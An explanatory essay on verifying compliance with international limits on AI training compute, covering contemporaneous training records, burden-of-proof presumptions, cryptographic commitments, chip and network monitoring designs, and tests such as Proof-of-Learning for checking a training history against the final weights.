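# Contemporaneous training declarations and burden of proof in AI agreements

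## Why an inspector would want records made during training

A contemporaneous training declaration is a record of an AI training run that the developer makes during the run, or at least locks at that point so that nobody can replace it later. Researchers who study how states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement have proposed such records because an inspector can learn little about a model's past from the finished model. The agreement can also put the burden of proof on the developer, so that a developer whose model has no matching record is presumed to have broken the agreement unless it shows otherwise.

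In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance, and open to monitoring, every training run above a set amount of computation. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations and, two years later, one state presents a model that matches the best in the world. Its officials say the run took 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is under the limit, so they had nothing to declare. The other state suspects that the run used three times the limit, but its inspector receives only a copy of the model.

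That copy is a file of numbers called weights. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. In a training run, the developer feeds the network examples in batches, and after each batch a program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Each addition or multiplication is one FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total is the usual measure of the run's size. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash.

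*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,384 chips for training Llama 3.1 405B. One checkpoint of the model's 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes. The file is the same size after the first training step as after the last, and it doesn't record how many operations were performed in between. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk, and a US executive order used 10²⁶ until it was revoked in 2025. Both regimes relied on developers to report the total themselves, as the paper points out.

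### What the weights leave open

The inspector can test how capable the model is, but capability is a poor guide to how much computation was used to train it, because better training methods get more out of the same number of operations. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, base their whole analysis on the assumption that such progress may be rapid, and Daley concludes that a compliant run may produce the model the limit was meant to prevent. A strong model is therefore consistent both with the state's claim that it used good methods in a smaller run and with its rival's claim that it used ordinary methods in a bigger one.

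*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other gaps in testing publicly available products. Such testing misses models that a developer keeps in-house, and a dishonest developer may recognise the test and adjust the answers. Testing also may not settle questions about a model's history, such as whether it is open to misuse because its safeguards never worked well or because somebody removed them through further training.

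An inspector who looks inside the file faces a more basic obstacle, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Consider a toy network with two hidden units, the intermediate steps between input and output. It computes 3·f(2x) + 7·f(5x), where f is some fixed function, and its file lists the weights as 2, 5, 3, 7. If the two units are swapped, the network computes 7·f(5x) + 3·f(2x), which is the same sum for every x, but the file now lists 5, 2, 7, 3. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) sets out the same result for simple layered networks of any size. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) puts the number of such reorderings at no less than the product of the factorials of the layer widths, so two hidden layers of ten units each allow more than 13 trillion. These reorderings are harmless, but they show that behaviour does not determine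 the weights, so it can hardly determine the training that produced them.

The link is much tighter in the forward direction, from training history to weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed proposal for checking rules on training, observes that a run's settings, random seed and ordered data almost completely determine the final weights. Together with the intermediate checkpoints, these make up the training transcript. An inspector who has the transcript can rerun parts of the training and check whether the claimed history produces the weights. Shavit considers it plausible, but does not claim to prove, that a cheat would find it very difficult to construct a second legitimate transcript ending in exactly the same weights. The weights can therefore help an inspector test a history, but only if someone supplies it.

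### A duty and a presumption

The literature calls the party whose training is under scrutiny the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier, terms it borrows from computer security. The proposed rule has two parts:

- (a) Anyone who trains a model above a certain size must commit to the data, checkpoints and logs while the run is under way, and keep the originals for a later check.
- (b) If a model turns up and the Prover can show no matching record, whoever decides the case treats the model as the product of a violation until the Prover brings enough evidence against that conclusion.

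An agreement could adopt (a) alone. A missing record would then be an offence against the record-keeping duty, with whatever penalty the parties set, but it would settle nothing about the size of the run. Adopting (b) alone would be stranger, because developers would face a presumption for lacking records that nobody had told them to keep. Baker and colleagues draw a similar distinction in a footnote, where they note that a refusal to cooperate could be a procedural violation in its own right and could also be grounds for presuming a substantive one, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Shavit makes a comparison with financial audits, where refusing the checks is itself an indication of guilt. But both are discussing refusal, which a Prover chooses when the Verifier comes to inspect. A record can also be missing because a disk failed or a contractor was careless. Part (b) covers those cases as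 well, so it needs more justification than either work offers.

In the opening dispute, Daley's imagined agreement requires declarations only for runs above the limit, and the state says its run fell below it. If the duty to keep records also began at the limit, every compliant model would lack a record, and (b) would treat them all as violations. The duty therefore has to begin lower, say at 10²⁴ FLOP for a limit of 10²⁵, which means it also covers developers who never came near a violation.

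The record must date from the run itself because afterwards the Prover knows the final weights, and probably also what the Verifier suspects, and can write a history to suit. A Prover that has to fix its record step by step does not yet know which part anyone will examine. In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientific training runs, the researcher fixes the checkpoints at the end of each pass through the data, before a random draw selects the stretches that a checker will recompute. In *Training Witnesses*, which also concerns scientific papers rather than treaties, Liu and Sharma (2026) want records made during training to put the burden of proof "on the trainer" and save readers from having to repeat the run. An arms-control inspector has a further reason to want records early. Daley writes that the regime provides "information, not a warning" if the Verifier finds a forbidden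 run only after someone has finished and copied the model.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle roots

Training data and weights are trade secrets, and sometimes state secrets, but the Prover can commit to them without handing them over by publishing their hashes. A hash function is a program that reads a file of any length and returns a short fingerprint, called a hash, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a second file with the same hash. Once the Prover has published a hash, it therefore cannot later pass off a different file as the original. If the file's contents are easy to guess, an outsider could hash guesses until one matches, so the Prover adds a long random number to the file before hashing it and discloses that number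 only when it reveals the file.

A run produces far more than one file, and a Merkle root covers them all with a single value. Suppose that after the first week the Prover has four files: the settings (A), the list of training data (B), the first checkpoint (C) and the week's log (D). It hashes each and gets a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get e, and c and d together to get f. Finally it hashes e and f together:

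r = H(e, f), where e = H(a, b) and f = H(c, d)

The Prover publishes only r, the Merkle root. A year later the Verifier asks for the checkpoint, and the Prover hands over C along with the two hashes d and e. The Verifier computes c from the file, f from c and d, and r from e and f. If the result equals the published root, C is the file the Prover committed to, and the Verifier has not needed to see the settings, the data list or the log. With a million files, the Prover would supply about twenty extra hashes instead of two. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that developers publish one such value before training starts, covering a description of the model, the dataset and the starting weights.

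A commitment shows that a file existed by a certain time, which is useful only if that time is early enough. In an example from ordinary research, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) hashed each step of its plan in advance and anchored the hashes in the Bitcoin ledger, but for three steps the anchor came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results. For those steps, the only evidence of the order of events is the study's own logs. A commitment also doesn't show that a file is true, because a hash binds a trainer to an invented log just as firmly as to an honest one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a trainer who produces all the commitments could fabricate a consistent set for computations that never took place, so they want an independent witness on the network. Finally, the Verifier in the example can confirm that C belongs under the root, but cannot use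 r to find out whether the Prover left out a fifth file.

### Negative claims, and declarations that are correct but incomplete

The fifth file is an example of a general problem that Harack and colleagues describe as an asymmetric burden of proof, because showing that something exists is often straightforward while showing that something does not exist is hard. A state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove it lacks one. It can give a credible account of what a given research team does all day and still have great difficulty showing that no other team exists.

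They name three ways inspectors cope. First, inspectors anchor their work on declared sites, objects and activities, because these are limited in number and the claims about them are concrete enough to be proved false. Second, they look for omissions and inconsistencies. Third, they can make use of the limited supply of a key input. The more of a state's computing power the Verifier can trace to permitted work, the less remains for anything else. Shavit uses the same reasoning when he proposes to show that a forbidden run did not happen partly by showing which runs did. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) applies it to a single data centre, where the Prover would have to match its declared work to hashes of all the traffic in and out.

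Suppose the Prover's known chips can perform 10²⁷ FLOP a year and the Verifier accounts for 95 per cent of that. The remaining 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough for a training run larger than Llama 3.1 405B's and five times the limit in the opening dispute. To rule out a violation by accounting alone, the Verifier would have to trace more than 99 per cent. Even that assumes it knows about all the chips, and Harack and colleagues caution that it may not.

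Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs in it. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks correctness to show that a state has not diverted declared nuclear material, and completeness to show that it has no undeclared material. Completeness is much harder to establish. For 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency could vouch for all nuclear material in 75 of the 137 states that grant it wider access, and only for declared material in another 61. Baker and colleagues apply the same distinction to computing. If all declared large-scale uses comply with the rules and there are no undeclared ones, then every large-scale use complies.

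In the dispute over the model, the state might hand over a completely accurate record of a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that began from the weights of an earlier, undeclared run. The state would still not have shown the model's provenance, the chain of records that ties a model to all the runs behind it. The recording duty in part (a) mainly helps the Verifier check that records are correct. Part (b) is meant to make them complete by having an omission count against the state once a model is found with a gap in its history, but it has no effect on a model that stays hidden.

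### Which burden moves

"Burden of proof" covers two separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to offer some evidence on a point, and a party that offers none loses that point. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the judge is still undecided after hearing the evidence. A presumption can shift one burden without the other. Under the US federal *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption by default shifts only the burden of production. The Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* also explicitly leaves the "risk of nonpersuasion" where it was. Rule 301 of the Indiana Rules of Evidence adds that a presumption keeps its effect even after contrary evidence comes in. Whoever drafts a presumption can therefore choose how strong to make it, and an AI agreement could go further than all three rules by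 shifting the burden of persuasion as well.

The choice could decide the opening dispute. Suppose the state has no training records but produces electricity bills, invoices for rented chips and two engineers who describe the run. Under the federal rule it has met its burden, and the other state must now convince the panel that the run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, with little evidence besides the weights. Under Indiana's wording, the panel could still count the missing record against the state when weighing the bills and invoices. If the agreement moves the burden of persuasion to the state, the state must convince the panel that its run stayed below the limit, and it loses if the panel finds the two accounts equally likely.

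However the presumption is worded, the Verifier must first establish that no record matches the model, and this can be disputed. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a verification system for rival states, points out that a hash may fail to match because of cheating, a memory error caused by a cosmic ray or a fault in the checking software, and that the mismatch does not show which. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest a graduated response that starts with a request for clarification, then moves to focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally temporary shutdowns and partial penalties. A presumption that shifts only the burden of production suits the early steps, because it only requires the developer to answer. One that shifts the burden of persuasion can lead to the most severe steps because a file is missing, even if an honest developer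 lost it when a disk failed.

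## System designs: how a run is committed, logged and later checked

A missing record counts against a developer only if an honest developer would normally have one. Nobody has built a system that could ensure honest developers have such records for the largest training runs, but researchers have worked out several designs in detail. In the three below, the Prover keeps the data and weights, while the Verifier receives hashes and later chooses parts of the record to check. The designs differ mainly in how they link the hashes to the chips that actually did the training.

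### Snapshots from inside the chip

This line of work begins with Shavit's proposal of March 2023, which makes use of the way developers train large models. Such a model doesn't fit into one chip's memory, so they split its weights into slices called shards, and each chip updates its own shard after every training step. At any moment the chip's memory therefore holds a fresh product of the run. The record comes about in five steps:

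1. At random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's calculations, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the shard into the Prover's storage.
2. The firmware hashes the copy. It either keeps the hash in a part of the chip's memory where nothing else can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts.
3. The Prover reports the hash to the Verifier, along with hashes of the training transcript that explains it.
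4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They check each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
5. The Prover loads the matching transcript into a cluster of computers that both sides trust. There the Verifier reruns parts of the training to see whether they lead to the logged shard, and tests the transcript against the rules.

The timing has to be random because a Prover that knew it in advance could load fake weights just beforehand. The Verifier never sees the data or the weights, only hashes and test results.

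A shard alone doesn't show whether it came from a large or small run, so Shavit wants a transcript for every run that left a snapshot on an inspected chip, however small. In this system, the duty to keep records would apply even to runs far below 10²⁴ FLOP.

Two further rules make a false history harder to write. The Prover commits to its settings and its sequence of data when training starts, and the chip logs a hash of that commitment, proving that the commitment came before the snapshot. The Prover must also start every run from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed. Otherwise it could split one long run into several short ones and declare each as a separate run that started from existing weights. The same rule would expose a run that was recorded truthfully but started from an undeclared model's weights. The Prover can't fully commit to its data in advance in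 reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the data doesn't exist when training begins. Shavit also formally defines a transcript that is hard to fake, but leaves it to others to find a method that satisfies the definition.

The number of inspections follows from simple odds. Suppose the limit is about 10²⁵ FLOP. A snapshot from before the run passes the limit proves nothing, so Shavit calculates the chance of catching a run that goes on to twice the limit. The second half of that run would occupy 314 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year. At one snapshot every ten days, a chip has a 95 per cent chance of logging at least one in a 30-day period. If the Prover owns 100,000 chips, an inspector who picks one at random finds evidence of the run with probability

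(314 / 100,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.003

The Verifier needs 771 inspections a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. Catching a run of this size anywhere in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast, would take about 232,000 inspections. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

### A chain of hashes and a tap on the network

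Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to avoid depending on special features inside the chips. They estimate that custom hardware good enough for verification would take six to ten years to develop and deploy, and they doubt that rival states would trust the few companies able to make it. In their design of June 2026, the value that the Prover publishes before training is built as follows:

h = H(H(architecture) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(initial weights))

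The sign ‖ means that the items are joined end to end. "Architecture" here means a full description of one training step, including the shape of the model, the number formats, the order of additions and the way the program draws each batch of data. The Verifier sees only the hash of this description.

So far the Prover has only announced a plan. In the next step, called a genesis proof, the Verifier picks random items from the committed dataset, and the Prover must carry out one complete training step on them from the committed weights and prove that the result is correct. The Prover can't prepare the answer beforehand because it doesn't know which items the Verifier will pick.

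From then on the Prover adds a link to a public chain after every step. Leaving out a fixed label, each link has the form

linkₜ = H(linkₜ₋₁ ‖ rootₜ ‖ tapₜ ‖ t)

where rootₜ commits to the weights and other results of step t, and tapₜ is a fingerprint of the network traffic during that step. Each link contains the one before it, so a Prover that wanted to alter step 500 would also have to alter every later link, and the Verifier already has those.

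The traffic fingerprint comes from a network tap, a device that the Verifier installs on the cables between the servers. When thousands of chips train one model, their servers have to exchange results at every step, and the tap hashes this traffic. A cheaper variant uses a network card with signed firmware instead, which the paper rates as weaker against a well-resourced opponent.

For the later checks, the Verifier chooses a secret random number before training and publishes a commitment to it. It reveals the number only after it has signed the end of the chain, and the number then determines which steps the Prover must prove. If the Prover knew the number earlier, it could cheat only on steps that would not be checked. A variant allows challenges during training by dividing the run into windows, each with its own secret number. For each chosen step, the Prover loads the saved weights, repeats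 the calculation and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The proof must agree with both the chain and the tap.

If the Prover can't produce a chosen item, the Verifier rejects the record without drawing a replacement. In the variant with windows, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also treat late proofs and failed reruns as non-compliance. This comes close to the presumption in part (b), but rejecting a record does not establish that the run broke a limit on computation.

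The Prover can add a ceiling on total computation to the value it publishes at the start. Each step proof then includes a running total and fails if that total exceeds the ceiling. If the state in Daley's example had published a ceiling of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP before it began, the later dispute would have been much narrower. The origin of the initial weights would still have been open to dispute, because the basic design fixes those weights without establishing where they came from. The paper lists proof of their origin as a later addition whose specifications are not ready. The design also covers only the main training phase of models that use all their weights on every input. It would need extensions to cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that activate only some of their weights at a time.

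### Recording everything and choosing later

The taps have a larger role in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It assumes two rival states, neither of which trusts any chip the other could have tampered with. One rule Cankaya imagines them agreeing to would require developers to commit every checkpoint, with the training data behind it, to at least one independent body.

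The taps sit on the links into and out of a group of servers and hash all the traffic without interpreting it. An optical splitter sends identical copies of the hashes to both sides. The Prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice if a tap sent out anything else. It also keeps the plaintext and can write a manifest, a list of claims about which hashes belong to which job.

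The Verifier can challenge any of these hashes months later. The Prover must then load the matching plaintext onto a sealed set of computers in its own data centre. At least three separate machines, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, reassemble the files, check them against the hashes and rerun the claimed work. The machines output a verdict only if their results match. The Prover fails the challenge outright if it can't supply the plaintext or if a file has the wrong hash. If the rerun gives a different result, an investigation follows.

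Keeping everything, instead of fixing the tests in advance, lets the parties apply new rules or better screening software to old traffic. A cheat would have to guess today what software written in two years could detect.

The design is more developed for the everyday use of finished models than for training. The servers in a training run exchange far more data than a model's users do. To monitor it, Cankaya says, the Verifier would need either a guarded perimeter around the entire cluster or taps on its fastest internal links, where it would probably have to sample the light signals because there is too much data to record. It is not yet known whether those taps would work at a realistic cost. If the Prover can send data around the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines, the hashes will be accurate but incomplete. The design therefore includes guards, inspections, filters and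 jamming equipment.

### Why the Prover can't be the only witness

Recomputing a training step shows that the calculation is correct, but not which cluster performed it or when. A Prover could carry out a permitted run in secret on rented chips and save every checkpoint. A year later, it could publish the hashes one by one as though its main cluster were doing the run now, while that cluster trains a forbidden model. The chain would have no gaps, every file would match its hash, and any step the Verifier recomputed would come out right, but the record would be false. With less effort, a Prover could invent the checkpoints altogether and hope that the Verifier samples none of the bad steps. A tap on the main cluster's cables would expose both tricks, because the traffic would come from the forbidden model and would not match the published steps.

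The Verifier then has to trust the witness. Shavit's witness is firmware on a chip that the Prover owns and can take apart, so inspectors look for physical damage. A chipmaker working with its government could still have built in a way to switch the logging off. The tap that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose monitors traffic between servers but not between chips inside one server, and their security analysis doesn't cover a tap that colludes with the Prover. Cankaya's design addresses collusion by having rival parties build and check the equipment, but this requires much more physical security.

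Recording and checking a training run is much easier when everyone trusts the observer. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working platform that trains models for its users. A user uploads a dataset, a model and the settings, but can't run any code. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a record called an AI bill of materials. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check whether a given file belongs to that run. On a computer with one consumer graphics card, each record took about 0.4 seconds to produce, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

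The platform can certify the run because it controls it. It also stores the plaintext, which the three treaty designs leave with the Prover. It supports only a few standard kinds of training, because a user who could run arbitrary code could also falsify the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues have not yet added a way to link one model's record to those of its predecessors, so a model that started from an undeclared one would still receive a valid certificate. Their results are good evidence that recording a run as it happens can be quick and automatic, but little evidence of how this would work between two states that would never let a common observer hold their data.

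### What random checks catch

In all three treaty designs, the Verifier checks only a sample, because repeating everything would take as much compute as the original training. Suppose a transcript consists of 1,000 segments, each leading from one checkpoint to the next, and the Verifier recomputes 60 of them at random. If 5 per cent of the segments are false, each check has a 95 per cent chance of picking a true one. The chance that all 60 are true is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5 per cent, so the Verifier catches at least one false segment about 95 per cent of the time. If only one segment is false, the 60 checks have a 6 per cent chance of including it. The Verifier would have to recompute 950 segments to be 95 per cent sure of finding it.

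The number of checks needed depends on the share of false entries to be detected and hardly at all on the length of the record. By Cankaya's figures, 300 checks without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a false share above about 1 per cent, and 3,000 rule out a share above 0.1 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that if 1 per cent of all steps are false, checks on 1,000 steps would miss all of them about four times in 100,000. But in a run of 100,000 steps, the same checks would miss a single false step 99 times out of 100.

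One false segment can hide the whole violation. In Daley's dispute, the declared figure is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the rival suspects the run used 3 × 10²⁵. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 segments are true, but the Prover used the undeclared 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP between checkpoints 500 and 501, where the transcript shows only a few hours of ordinary training. Random recomputation would find the false segment 6 per cent of the time. The Verifier can improve its odds by always checking the first segment and then those in which the weights changed unusually much.

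A tap would help more, because the hidden training also produces traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the Verifier can detect extra steps by comparing the number of exchanges the tap counted with the number of steps the Prover published. Extra data is also easy to detect. If the Prover trained on twice as much data as it committed to, half its steps used undeclared items, and seven random checks catch at least one of those steps 99 per cent of the time.

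### Accounting for the chips

Even if all 1,000 segments are true, the Verifier has confirmed only one run and learned nothing about any others. Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared runs into two tasks: accounting for all large-scale work in known data centres, and making sure that no large hidden clusters exist. A sensible cheat will choose the easiest route, so they put the system's overall chance of detection at roughly that of its weakest part. If the Verifier catches 95 per cent of false transcripts but would find a secret data centre only 30 per cent of the time, the overall chance is about 30 per cent. A Prover could also split a violation between a known cluster and a hidden one so that each half looks too small to matter. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each task at, say, half the overall limit.

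In a known data centre, the gap between the declared work and the chips' capacity is hard to interpret, because chips normally spend much of their time waiting for data. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days at full speed. Suppose the Prover declares jobs that add up to 40 per cent of that maximum and says that the rest was waiting time. If its engineers had actually got the chips to run at 55 per cent, the undeclared work would be nearly 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a forbidden run.

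The Verifier therefore needs an independent estimate of how heavily the chips were used. Baker and colleagues suggest power meters and other sensors, but they list predicting how efficiently a given job could run on a given cluster, and how much power it would draw, as an unsolved problem. Cankaya would get the estimate from the reruns, since an exact rerun also shows how heavily the original job used the chips. Cankaya also suggests having the Prover periodically fill all of a machine's memory and storage with random data and answer quick questions about it, which would erase anything a hidden job had left there.

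The main tool against hidden clusters is a register of who owns each chip. Shavit notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors could count each factory's output and track it through every sale. If chips or unfinished wafers disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. This is also a presumption based on a missing record, but it seems easier to defend for hardware than for data because companies rarely lose thousands of expensive chips by accident.

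The register would have gaps because manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features the design needs, and governments may be unable to find them. AI chips are also used for other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit would exempt some chips from logging until there is a reliable way to tell that work from training, so the Verifier could vouch only for the chips that the Prover had opened to monitoring. A Prover with many exempt chips could pass every check on its declared runs and still have enough chips for an undeclared one.

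### How far a design study can go

The designs make a good case that such a system is feasible in principle. If the hash function is secure, the witness is honest and the Verifier chooses its samples after the Prover has committed, the detection rates follow from arithmetic. But some components are still missing. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are at an early stage, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a 2026 survey-style paper, treats small add-on modules as the natural place to start. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and say that one, proving the backward half of a training step for even a small language model, could force them to redesign the protocol. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months.

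A state trying to defeat the finished system would attack the cables, the firmware and the guards before it attacked the mathematics. Cankaya warns that a state could build a copy of the whole installation, practise on it in secret and use only the methods that worked reliably. In the draft's favour, a state that wants to stay undetected can't risk even one failed attempt. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the checks based on chips and network devices until those checks have been developed and tested much further.

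None of these studies measures how often an honest Prover would fail to produce a record on request. Cankaya wants the parties to run trials before they put the system into use, to learn what usually causes false alarms. Until someone runs such trials at scale, treaty drafters will have no figure for how suspicious a gap in the record should be.

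## Definitions and experiments: can a record be checked against the run?

All three treaty designs assume that a Verifier can tell a true record from a false one by rerunning part of the training run. A Prover that wanted to cheat would build its false record to pass this test. In 2023 Shavit set out what a reliable test would have to achieve, and several groups have since built candidate tests and tried them on small models.

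### What the check has to achieve

Shavit calls the goal a Proof-of-Training-Transcript. It consists of rules for how the Prover trains and reports, and rules for how the Verifier checks the report against the weights. Together they must meet three conditions:

- The Verifier accepts a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small.
- The check takes at most time J.
- No algorithm that runs in less than time F can turn the true transcript into a spoofed one that the Verifier accepts with probability above 1 − δ₂.

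A transcript counts as spoofed only if its data or settings differ from the true ones by at least a set amount. Leaving out a handful of documents might not qualify, which would matter for a rule against dangerous training data but hardly at all in Daley's dispute, where the two sides' figures differ almost fourfold. The protection against forgery also depends on δ₂. If δ₂ were 0.05, a forgery that passed 90 per cent of the time would not violate the definition, so the parties would need a value close to 1.

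The idea grew out of an easier problem, proving who owns a model. Jia and colleagues introduced Proof-of-Learning in 2021 so that a developer could support its claim by producing the checkpoints saved during training. A false claimant there has the final weights and the training data, but not the order in which the model saw the data, and has no reason to forge a history if forging takes more compute than training. A Prover under a treaty has the whole true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more compute on forgery than the original run used. Suppose the state in Daley's dispute really used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and could forge a compliant history with another 3 × 10²⁵. It would have used twice the compute to get a model that its rival has agreed not to build, and some governments would think that worthwhile. F therefore has to be well above the compute used for the run itself.

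Shavit sees an advantage for the Verifier in that the Prover has to commit to its transcript without knowing which tests it will face. The Verifier can therefore collect tests in secret, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its detection methods secret. This secrecy may deter cheating, but it fits badly with a rebuttable presumption, because a developer can hardly rebut a finding if the Verifier won't explain the test behind it.

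Two years after Shavit's proposal, Baker and colleagues still listed how to test for data and code designed to fool a partial rerun as an open research problem.

### Retraining a sample within a tolerance

In Proof-of-Learning, the Verifier checks that the starting weights look random and then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, each pair k training steps apart. It loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result W′ with the recorded later checkpoint W. It accepts the segment if

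‖W′ − W‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, calculated as for two points in space, and ε is the tolerance.

The tolerance is necessary because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different answers when adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 to 101. Chips split each sum among thousands of parallel processes, and the order in which these finish can vary from one run to the next. The next training step then starts from slightly different weights, so the weights of two runs with the same data, settings and seed gradually diverge.

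A wide tolerance makes cheating easier, but a narrow one fails honest Provers. *SciCheck* notes that researchers soon got spoofed records past the original scheme, some of which took less computation to make than honest training. One response has been to measure honest drift more carefully. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare gradients, the corrections that the training program calculates at each step, because later operations such as rescaling can hide a deviation before it reaches the weights. They ran the same training on ten types of chip, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and used the differences between these honest runs to set a boundary for acceptable drift.

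They tested this on further training of the language models Qwen3-4B and BERT-large, the image classifier ResNet-152 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After calibrating on 100 steps, they checked the next 3,000 honest steps, and at most 0.43 per cent of them fell outside the boundary on either of two measures. They then widened the boundary threefold and altered 200 of 1,000 intervals, for example by processing only nine tenths of each batch. The check caught every altered interval and rejected no honest one.

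In a harder test, they altered the training to change the model's answers in chosen cases while staying within each check's limits. The table shows how often this worked against a Proof-of-Learning-style distance test. The columns give the number of training steps between the checkpoints compared.

| Model | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
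| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

None of the alterations got past the gradient check, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. The distance test has to allow for more honest drift as that interval grows. Developers of large models don't save a checkpoint after every step, so a treaty Verifier would be working with the longer intervals in the table, where the distance test is weaker.

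The gradient check covers only deviations that show up in the gradients. It also assumes that nobody tampers with the optimiser's stored state, the running averages that many training programs use to set the size of each correction. The Prover must also hand over the evidence in readable form. In the main tests on Qwen3-4B, training changed only about 25 million of the model's four billion weights.

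False alarms become more likely as the number of checks grows. If 0.43 per cent of honest checks fail independently, a sample of 60 has a 23 per cent chance of containing at least one false alarm. The wider boundary reduces this risk, but it rejected up to 1.1 per cent of honest intervals when Su and colleagues calibrated it on one dataset and applied it to another. At that rate, 60 checks would produce at least one false alarm almost half the time. A single failed segment is therefore a reason to rerun it or ask questions, but weak grounds for presuming a violation.

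### Was the declared data used?

Retraining takes too much compute to apply to every segment. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a test that needs less compute and could cover every segment. Under their goal, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data, the Verifier must accept an honest account of the training data with high probability and reject any false one that a forger could feasibly compute, however much compute the forger uses. Their Verifier sees the data and the weights, and they leave confidentiality to later work.

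Their test makes use of a habit of neural networks. Just after a model has trained on an example, it does unusually well on that example, and the effect then fades. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

where loss is the size of the model's error and held-out examples are ones the model never trained on. If the record is true, M should on average peak at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained d. This is what they found with GPT-2 Small and with models from the Pythia family, two sets of openly available language models. The pattern was clearer in the Pythia model with a billion parameters than in the one with 70 million, and in a GPT-2 run it survived a second pass through the same data.

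The Verifier can use the same measurements to check whether the Prover skipped some of the declared data. The Verifier measures how much M rose during a segment and finds the level that 10 per cent of held-out examples fall below. Suppose that only 1 per cent of examples fall below that level when the model has trained on them. If the Prover secretly skipped half the segment, about 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5% of the segment's examples would fall below it. Dividing by the 10 per cent for held-out examples gives 55 per cent, an upper estimate of the share skipped. A small random sample of examples is enough for this check.

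Choi and colleagues combine the test with occasional retraining and strict rules on the starting weights and data order. They report that the combination catches every attack on Proof-of-Learning published by then, using as little as 1.3 per cent of the original run's computation. They present it as an initial proposal without a proof of security, and acknowledge that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a false record that differs in only a few data points.

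The test is much weaker at detecting extra data. A model trained on everything in the record plus a large amount of other data still shows the expected peaks for the declared examples. Liu and Sharma compared methods in 2026 and found that the 2023 test could not reliably detect added data. Undeclared extra training is the most likely violation of a limit on computation, so this gap is more serious for a treaty than for a dispute over whether a developer used the data it advertised.

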